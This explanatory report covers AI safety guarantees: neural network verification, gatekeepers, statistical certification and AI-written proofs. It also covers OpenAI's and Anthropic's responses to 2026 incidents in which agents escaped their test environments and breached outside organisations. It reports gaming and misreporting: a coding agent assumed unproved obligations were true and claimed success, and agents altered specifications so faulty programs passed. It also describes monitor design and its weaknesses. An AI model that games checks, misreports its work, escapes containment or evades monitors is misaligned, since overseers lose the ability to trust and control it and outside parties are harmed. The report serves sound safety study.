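Insurers could act without such a trial because they had collected claims from many hospitals over many years. The claims showed which accidents were expensive and what had usually gone wrong, although they could not prove that a monitor would have helped. Requiring a monitor that turned out not to help would also have cost relatively little, since an oximeter cost a few thousand dollars and served thousands of patients, while a single case of brain damage could cost an insurer millions.

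Insurance speeds up adoption when claims are frequent enough to reveal a pattern and insurers can check whether customers take the precaution and set premiums accordingly. When a failure has never happened, insurers have no claims to learn from, so they have to guess the premium or exclude the risk. If they exclude it, customers have to decide for themselves whether prevention is worth the money.

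## What guarantees can AI systems be given today, and at what cost?

Safety guarantees exist for some parts of AI systems but not others, and the industry can be late in adopting only those that exist. Researchers can prove useful properties of small neural networks, but they cannot yet prove that a frontier model, the kind of large general-purpose system behind current chatbots and coding agents, will never do serious harm. Proofs about ordinary software, including software that AI systems write, have become much cheaper to produce.

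### Calculating what a neural network can do

A neural network passes numbers through layers of weighted sums. Between layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, or parameters, so engineers have no handwritten code to compare with a requirement. Instead, a verifier uses a method called bound propagation, which takes a range of possible inputs and calculates limits on the output, layer by layer.

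Consider a tiny network with two inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

Suppose that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers and leave them unchanged, so y lies between 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

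This proves that y is always below 1, but not that it is always below 0.7, which is also true. Neither ReLU changes its input here, so y equals x₁ − x₂ + x₂, or x₁, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Interval bounds are looser because they add the highest value of x₁ − x₂, which requires x₂ to be 0.1, to the highest value of x₂, which is 0.3. A failed proof therefore does not show that a property is false.

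Better verifiers track formulas instead of just ranges, so x₂ cancels out and they find the exact answer. This becomes harder when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. For example, if x₂ could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, ReLU(x₂) never rises above 0.75(x₂ + 0.1), the straight line joining its values at the two ends of this range. The verifier can use this line as an upper bound. Since x₁ − x₂ is still always positive, y is at most x₁ − x₂ + 0.75(x₂ + 0.1), which is never more than 0.7, whereas interval bounds would give 1.0.

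When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, a strategy called branch and bound. In the original example, cutting the range of x₂ into three equal pieces lowers the interval bound on y to 0.667 in every piece, which proves that y stays below 0.7. But a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and if each were cut into three, the number of cases would have 1,466 digits. For such networks, verifiers usually split on whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. Thirty ReLUs whose input could be either still allow about a billion combinations, although good bounds can rule out many of them at once.

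### What the best verifiers can handle

The main test of these tools is a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how 13 tools attempted up to 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
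|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight |
| Filter for chatbot questions | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its rephrasings gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice to turn obeys ten rules |
| Small image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label |
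| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | Sensor errors have a limited effect, and the estimate moves in the right direction |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the label |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. This 94% success rate is a poor guide to how often verification would work in practice, because the participants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include.

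VGGNet-16, the largest network, also makes the field look more advanced than it is. It featured in only 18 problems, and some of those allowed just one pixel to change. Language models are transformers, but the competition's transformers had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as those transformers.

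Another obstacle, besides size, is that a proof needs a property someone can write down. The property checked for the chatbot filter comes closest to a safety property for language. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a box-shaped region that contains the lists for the sentence and several rephrasings. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new rephrasing might fall outside the box.

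The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also prove results for exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. The same kind of gap made the factorial program in OCaml go wrong.

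Getting a proof about an image classifier can also mean accepting lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to verify. In the table below, a step is one unit of brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and the last column counts only images for which the verifier proved that no permitted change could produce a wrong label.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Correct | Correct with proof |
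|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A manufacturer that wants the guarantee would therefore have to accept many more everyday errors to gain protection against small disturbances, which could make the product less safe overall. Attempting the proofs also takes computing time. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran for the full 1,000 seconds without an answer, for a total of about 35 days.

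Neural network verification is ready for engineers to try on very small networks, although *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 report both call it an open problem. When Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of ACAS Xu in 2017, some proofs took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains how to run the winning verifier from the company's commercial software, starting with its first release of 2026. A company that puts a network of this size into a safety-critical product without trying to verify it might soon count as late. The same doesn't apply to a frontier developer that lacks a proof about its whole model, because nobody has shown how to produce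 one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers propose to get round the size of frontier models by checking what a model produces instead of the model itself. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
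- a verifier, which produces evidence that others can check that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI system decides how much water to release from a reservoir. The water level is now 85, and the specification requires it to stay below 100. According to the world model, up to 10 units flow in each day. If the AI system proposes releasing 4 units a day for three days, the level could rise by 6 a day and reach 103, so the verifier rejects the plan. If it proposes releasing 6 a day, the level could reach at most 97, so the plan passes. The verifier doesn't have to examine the AI system, so the system's size doesn't matter. A program that lets through only plans proven in this way to meet the specification is called a gatekeeper.

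The guarantee depends on the world model. If a storm brings in 20 units a day, more than the model allows for, the approved plan could flood the valley. So Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They also accept weaker evidence than a proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Some researchers argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. OpenAI had people examine the model behind ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently. Conditions also change. A self-driving car may complete a million miles without trouble, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they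 get used to seeing them.

Critics mostly doubt that anyone can build the world model and the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers several objections, including those in an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. One commenter on the post dismissed as "risible" the idea of a world model that is both reliably cautious and useful. For the reservoir, if the model allows for any conceivable storm, the verifier may reject every plan, including the safest one, but if the model leaves out the worst storms, the guarantee no longer covers them.

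People are much harder to model than reservoirs. Another commenter on the same post asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if the solution were to restrict AI systems to tasks that people can specify formally.

Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to a different criticism, that supporters of the approach expect failure rates of zero. He pointed out that the specification can contain probabilities, so the approach needs only a known limit on the risk. His correction is fair, but it doesn't solve the modelling problem, because a probability calculated from a wrong model will also be wrong.

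The approach therefore looks most promising for systems that engineers can already model well, such as power grids and computer programs, and least promising for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. Even some sceptics saw value in using AI to make software more secure, and the largest public programme supporting the idea has since shifted towards this use.

### How ARIA changed course

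The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA, launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's funding page, puts the budget at £59 million. ARIA originally planned to show that a gatekeeper could make frontier AI safe enough for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. It hoped this would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

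In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million to fund a team that would train AI systems to work with the programme's mathematical tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided to spend more on the tools themselves, which any AI company could use. This resembles delaying an investment because better tools are coming, except that ARIA also had something more useful to fund in the meantime.

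The second change was to the programme's purpose. Nora Ammann, who had become director by May 2026, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI for much of the work, while a separate team tries to break the results. Ammann cites HACMS, the programme that protected a helicopter from hackers, as evidence that this is possible in principle.

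The difficulty ARIA identified with gatekeepers is getting developers to agree to use them; it did not conclude that they are technically impossible. Incentives help explain this difficulty. A gatekeeper would slow down the developer that uses it, while most of the benefit would go to everyone else, and it would protect the public only from the AI systems behind it. A verified firewall, by contrast, protects the power company that buys it, whatever anyone else does. ARIA has moved from a guarantee that many competitors would have to adopt together to one that a single customer has a reason to buy.

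### Statistical certification

A buyer or regulator who cannot get a proof might accept a limit on the failure rate instead. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority should choose the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool called RoMA would then check whether a system meets the target. For an image classifier, RoMA works as follows:

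1. It makes many randomly altered copies of an image.
2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a bell curve, and rescales them if they don't.
4. It uses the curve to calculate how often a score would cross the limit that counts as failure.

RoMA needs no access to the network's parameters, so an outsider could run it on a commercial product. On ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons, it took less than 16 minutes and came within 1% of the exact failure probabilities, which took hours to calculate. On slightly larger networks, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours.

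The guarantee depends on a strong assumption about rare events. Suppose that 1,000 altered images give an average score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a score above 0.50 counts as failure. The failure threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a bell curve implies a failure rate of about one in a billion. If none of the 1,000 images failed, the rule of three supports only an upper bound of three in a thousand. The bell-curve estimate is three million times lower, and that difference comes entirely from assuming that scores follow the curve far beyond any score the test produced. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating software reliability applies here too, and the comparison on small networks does not resolve it for large ones.

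Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve, for example when language models read text with typing errors. The method also assumes that disturbances are random, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst one.

An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many randomly chosen images and uses a standard inequality to bound the sampling error. An estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires about 18,400 images. An estimate a hundred times more precise requires 10,000 times as many. With a practical number of images, statistical certification can therefore support modest claims, such as that a braking system recognises obstacles in at least 98% of defined conditions, but not the one-in-a-billion failure rates that aviation requires for flight controls.

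### Proofs written by AI systems

Even when engineers can't prove much about a model, they can prove properties of the software around it, such as the program that controls which files an AI agent may open. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties, such as that an AI system cannot send out data without permission, came ninth in importance. The report discloses that one co-author helped found a company that could profit from this recommendation.

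The usual objection to formal proof has been the cost of skilled human work, which AI systems are starting to reduce. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026), who works for the German security company secunet, used AI coding agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write security software in SPARK. Some aircraft engineers use this programming language, which is suited to formal proof. The agents wrote the code and the specification, and a tool called GNATprove broke the proof into small statements called proof obligations. Whenever GNATprove could not prove one, the agents used its error message to try again. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

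GNATprove verified all 49,280 proof obligations for about 78,000 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations belonged to one human-written component. Three of the other components together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. Philipp estimates that a junior developer would have needed six weeks for one of these, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, compared with six hours of supervision. That is a fortyfold saving in time, or about twentyfold after allowing for review and preparing the agent's instructions. He calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on a single case.

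Most of these proofs also establish much less than the seL4 proof did. The agents proved that several basic encryption routines calculate the right result. For the newer encryption schemes and all the communication protocols, they mainly proved that the program will not fail through errors such as reading outside its memory or overflowing a number. This guarantee is somewhat stronger than that of a memory-safe language, but a program can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing.

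Some of the agent's code passed its proofs but was still wrong. Its first version of FrodoKEM always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code passed every proof obligation and the official tests for that version, and only the tests for larger versions exposed the mistake. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. The proof succeeded, and when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independently written version, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. The agent's own tests might have repeated its mistake, so the independent program was a much better check.

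When it could not prove some obligations in an early project, the agent also cheated by inserting instructions to assume they were true and reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. He could not ban all exclusions, because SPARK cannot model some code, such as the part that communicates with the operating system, so someone still has to check which parts the proof covers.

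In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Microsoft researcher Lahiri (2026) gave AI agents 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones, each with a specification. The programs were typically about seven lines long. Since Python has no proof tool, the agents had to translate them into a language that does. An agent left free to handle the whole task produced proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones, so its proofs were no evidence that a program was correct.

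A proof tool can accept a faulty program if the agent changes what is being proved. One of Lahiri's example programs should add 1 to every number in a list and then take the average, but the faulty version adds 1 only once, to the total. For the list 0, 0 it returns 0.5 instead of 1. If the agent assumes that the list contains exactly one number, both versions give the same result, and the agent can prove the faulty one correct. It could also correct the fault while translating the program and then prove the corrected version instead.

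Lahiri divided the work into stages and hid the goal from the agent during translation, so that it had less opportunity to adjust the program to suit the proof. The system then gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs and was right 92% of the time, which means it correctly settled 57% of all the programs. An AI model that judged every program without producing a proof was right 72% of the time. Older and less capable models did much worse at the staged task, so the results may improve quickly. For now, a verdict that is wrong 8% of the time is useful for finding bugs but unsuitable as a safety guarantee.

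AI agents can already write much larger programs than these. Vibecheck, a neural network verifier that its developers created in two months, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8, came second in the 2026 competition. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but a company relying on its verdicts would still be trusting unproven, AI-written software to check another AI system.

Costs have therefore fallen most where someone else has already specified what the software should do. Philipp's encryption schemes had published standards and official tests, and his protocols had independent programs to communicate with. If human proof experts would have needed the six person-years that the seL4 team estimated for a similar kernel, a twentyfold saving would cut the cost from $1.2 million to $60,000 at the earlier illustrative rate. Nobody has yet shown that the saving holds for a proof that strong,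 or for updating the proof as programmers change the code. For an online shop, agreeing what the software should do might take half the effort, so even free proofs would only halve the cost.

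## What have arguments and incidents changed at AI developers?

Frontier developers began promising safety measures before their models had caused a serious accident, mostly in response to arguments about what more capable models might do. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both companies then changed how they train and test models. Comparing the periods before and after these disclosures gives a rough idea of what arguments and incidents each changed, although the arguments continued after the incidents.

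### Promises made before the incidents

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect the models' weights, which a thief could use to run a copy. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and her colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so some may have done more than their scores suggest, but outsiders could not check whether they had.

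At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks that said which risks they would not accept and how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three of the early frameworks it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. Lily Stelling and her colleagues graded these against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%.

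Arguments had therefore persuaded many companies to write rules, but a rule about halting is tested only when halting would hurt the company's business. Anthropic had pledged in 2023 to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone bears all the commercial harm, and the public gains little if a competitor builds a similar model anyway. The pledge barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from the danger levels it had defined, but constrained it more as the models improved.

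### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off.

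Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared more than two months before the intrusion. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review excluded most of the period in which the company missed those signs.

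OpenAI did not learn reliably from near misses, but it had responded better to trouble with another model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role in the intrusion.

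### How the two companies responded

The table lists the main measures OpenAI and Anthropic announced after the breaches. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, and reinforcement learning is a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A measure counts as a step towards a stronger guarantee if it supports a specific safety claim that outsiders could in principle check.

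| Date in 2026 | Response | Duration | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools | Lifted separately for each workload | Pause |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI stops reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Pause |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Pause |
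| August | OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools | Still in place in November | More monitoring |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halts outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Pause |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | 11 days | Pause |
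| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | Pause |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases in training | OpenAI reports using safety cases by November | Step towards a stronger guarantee |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes frontier training without live internet access | Still in place in November | Step towards a stronger guarantee |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-level access for six METR staff | No end date reported | Change of organisation |
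| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | Four months for one of them | Change of organisation |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Pause |
| By 30 November | Anthropic moves more than 100 extra staff to safety work | No end date reported | Change of organisation |
| By 30 November | Anthropic makes each much stronger model wait before helping to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Pause |

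Eight of these 14 measures are pauses. A pause makes a model safer only if the developer uses the time well. OpenAI began its September pause after a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company then fixed.

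OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a much weaker claim than saying no such route existed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

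OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was worse than its predecessor at honestly reporting its actions and at asking permission before going ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. A company might withhold an unreliable assistant for commercial reasons alone, so the decision is weak evidence that the July breaches had changed OpenAI's standards, though the breaches may have made staff take the test results more seriously.

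### Incidents or thresholds?

OpenAI might have taken some of these measures without the intrusion because it already had written rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented routes. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

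On 7 August 2026, about four weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both this finding and the intrusion as reasons for slowing down, so the two-week pause can't be attributed to either one alone.

The reasons for the monitoring rules are easier to identify. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier, weaker model than Astra. The intrusion probably prompted this rule, because it had exposed a gap in monitoring this kind of work, and a rule about Critical models would not explain such wide coverage. After 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. That requirement follows from Astra's possible Critical status, and the company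 might well have imposed it even without the attack on Hugging Face.

The law may also explain part of the response. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices met new requirements in California and Europe. But the immediate shutdown of code execution in July is hard to explain without the incident, since OpenAI had been running the same kind of work under the same rules the week before.

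More than a year before OpenAI thought it might have a Critical model, people had decided what such a model would require. The company therefore did not have to start that debate from nothing, which makes the threshold itself a success for argument. However, Anthropic's experience in February shows that a developer can rewrite its rule before the rule becomes burdensome to follow. OpenAI kept its rule, but said in August that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework.

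### Monitoring

The clearest lasting change has been more monitoring. In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each piece of text it generates. They pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and use of tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem.

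OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The company pays this on every run, so managers may be tempted to cut the expense if several years pass without a serious alert.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two tests of the monitoring system. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July intrusion, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI had studied the intrusion while improving its safeguards. The September escape is better evidence because OpenAI had not planned it. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

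But one success cannot show that the system is reliable. A monitor that catches only 5% of escapes still has a 5% chance of catching the first, so after a single catch the conventional 95% lower bound on the system's detection rate is just 5%. One of the weaknesses METR and Redwood reported in October could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review that began after the July intrusion.

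### Safety cases for training

Researchers had proposed a more demanding kind of evidence well before the breaches. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The same year, Anthropic sketched several possible safety cases. It thought a mathematical guarantee of a system's real-world safety was probably infeasible, but it still wanted developers to offer an argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

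OpenAI published its guidelines on 29 September 2026, almost two years later and about 11 weeks after the intrusion. They cover training a model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the recommendations. Developers should make sure training doesn't reward cheating, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and have monitoring systems pause a dangerous run automatically. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model. If graders could reward reasoning that merely looked innocent, the model might learn to leave out its real plans, and monitors would have less evidence of them.

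The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to staff or customers using finished models. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November it described them as a process it had already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must also pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. This is closer to Feakins and colleagues' recommendation that a safety case begin with development, but OpenAI still writes the case and decides whether it is good enough.

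Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, plans to test four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- training did not reward such behaviour;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim that models have made no attempts during internal use depends on how reliably monitors detect attempts. Suppose a model has made three independent attempts. If monitors catch half of all attempts, the chance that they miss all three is one in eight. If they catch 90%, the chance is one in a thousand. The absence of detected attempts is therefore good evidence only if someone has measured what share of attempts the monitors miss.

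Neither company has made a frontier model safe in the way the Paris engineers made their train software safe. Training without live internet access comes closest to a guarantee, because it limits what a model can reach however it behaves. A developer that trains this way is making a fairly precise claim that outsiders could test, but the protection ends once customers connect the finished model to the internet.

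### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Both companies had let outsiders test their models before. But as a researcher at Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about situations they don't cover. Evaluators inside a company can also see how it trains a model and which warnings it ignores.

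Anthropic has gone further in letting METR publish what it finds. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined confidential details. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the details. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

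OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirms it or independent evidence supports it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Assessors who see only the material needed for an agreed question can check the company's answer, but they may not discover that the question was the wrong one.

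Both companies choose their own reviewers, which makes independence a problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two firms already run a joint business group. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Talking to evaluators had already caused conflict at OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If staff fear for their jobs, evaluators with access to every document may still miss what employees know.

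OpenAI has also written clearer rules for when staff should escalate concerns, which addresses the missed warnings more directly than another outside review would. Whether the rules work depends on what happens to staff who escalate concerns.

### Slowing down without a new incident

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that argument can still persuade a developer to make a sacrifice. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company postponed pretraining from November to January to improve its security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, and said it would wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory. The delay came nine months after Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, so a company can pause without a formal commitment to do so.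 But without that commitment, outsiders can't tell in advance when it will.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress is like losing about 12 weeks the year before. The actual loss is probably smaller, because staff can work on other things before pretraining begins. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement.

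The delay cannot be credited to argument alone. Amodei first urged the industry to slow down in September, after both companies' breaches, which made his case easier to accept. But his essays also asked for things that no breach had shown to be necessary. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days.

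On the same day, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry should limit how capable models can become until developers show they have sufficient safeguards. One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. A perplexity of four means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely pieces of text. Developers could compare models this way if they agreed on which text to use and how to divide it up. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions, so a perplexity limit could miss dangerous progress. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

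Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei likewise concluded that the rules must become compulsory because voluntary action would not be enough. Established companies could also benefit from rules that smaller competitors find harder to meet, but the competitive problem is still real. The same problem had made Anthropic's original pledge hard to keep.

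### What happened with driverless cars

Driverless-car companies had to justify putting learned software on public roads before frontier AI developers faced a similar question. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The person in the driver's seat was looking at a phone, and Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

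Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It restarted on a smaller scale with two people in each car and the factory braking switched on. In 2019 it published a framework for a safety case, an outline of the claims it would have to support before its cars could drive themselves. Writing such an outline earlier might have exposed the missing provision for pedestrians, because someone would have had to claim that the car could deal with them and find evidence to support that claim.

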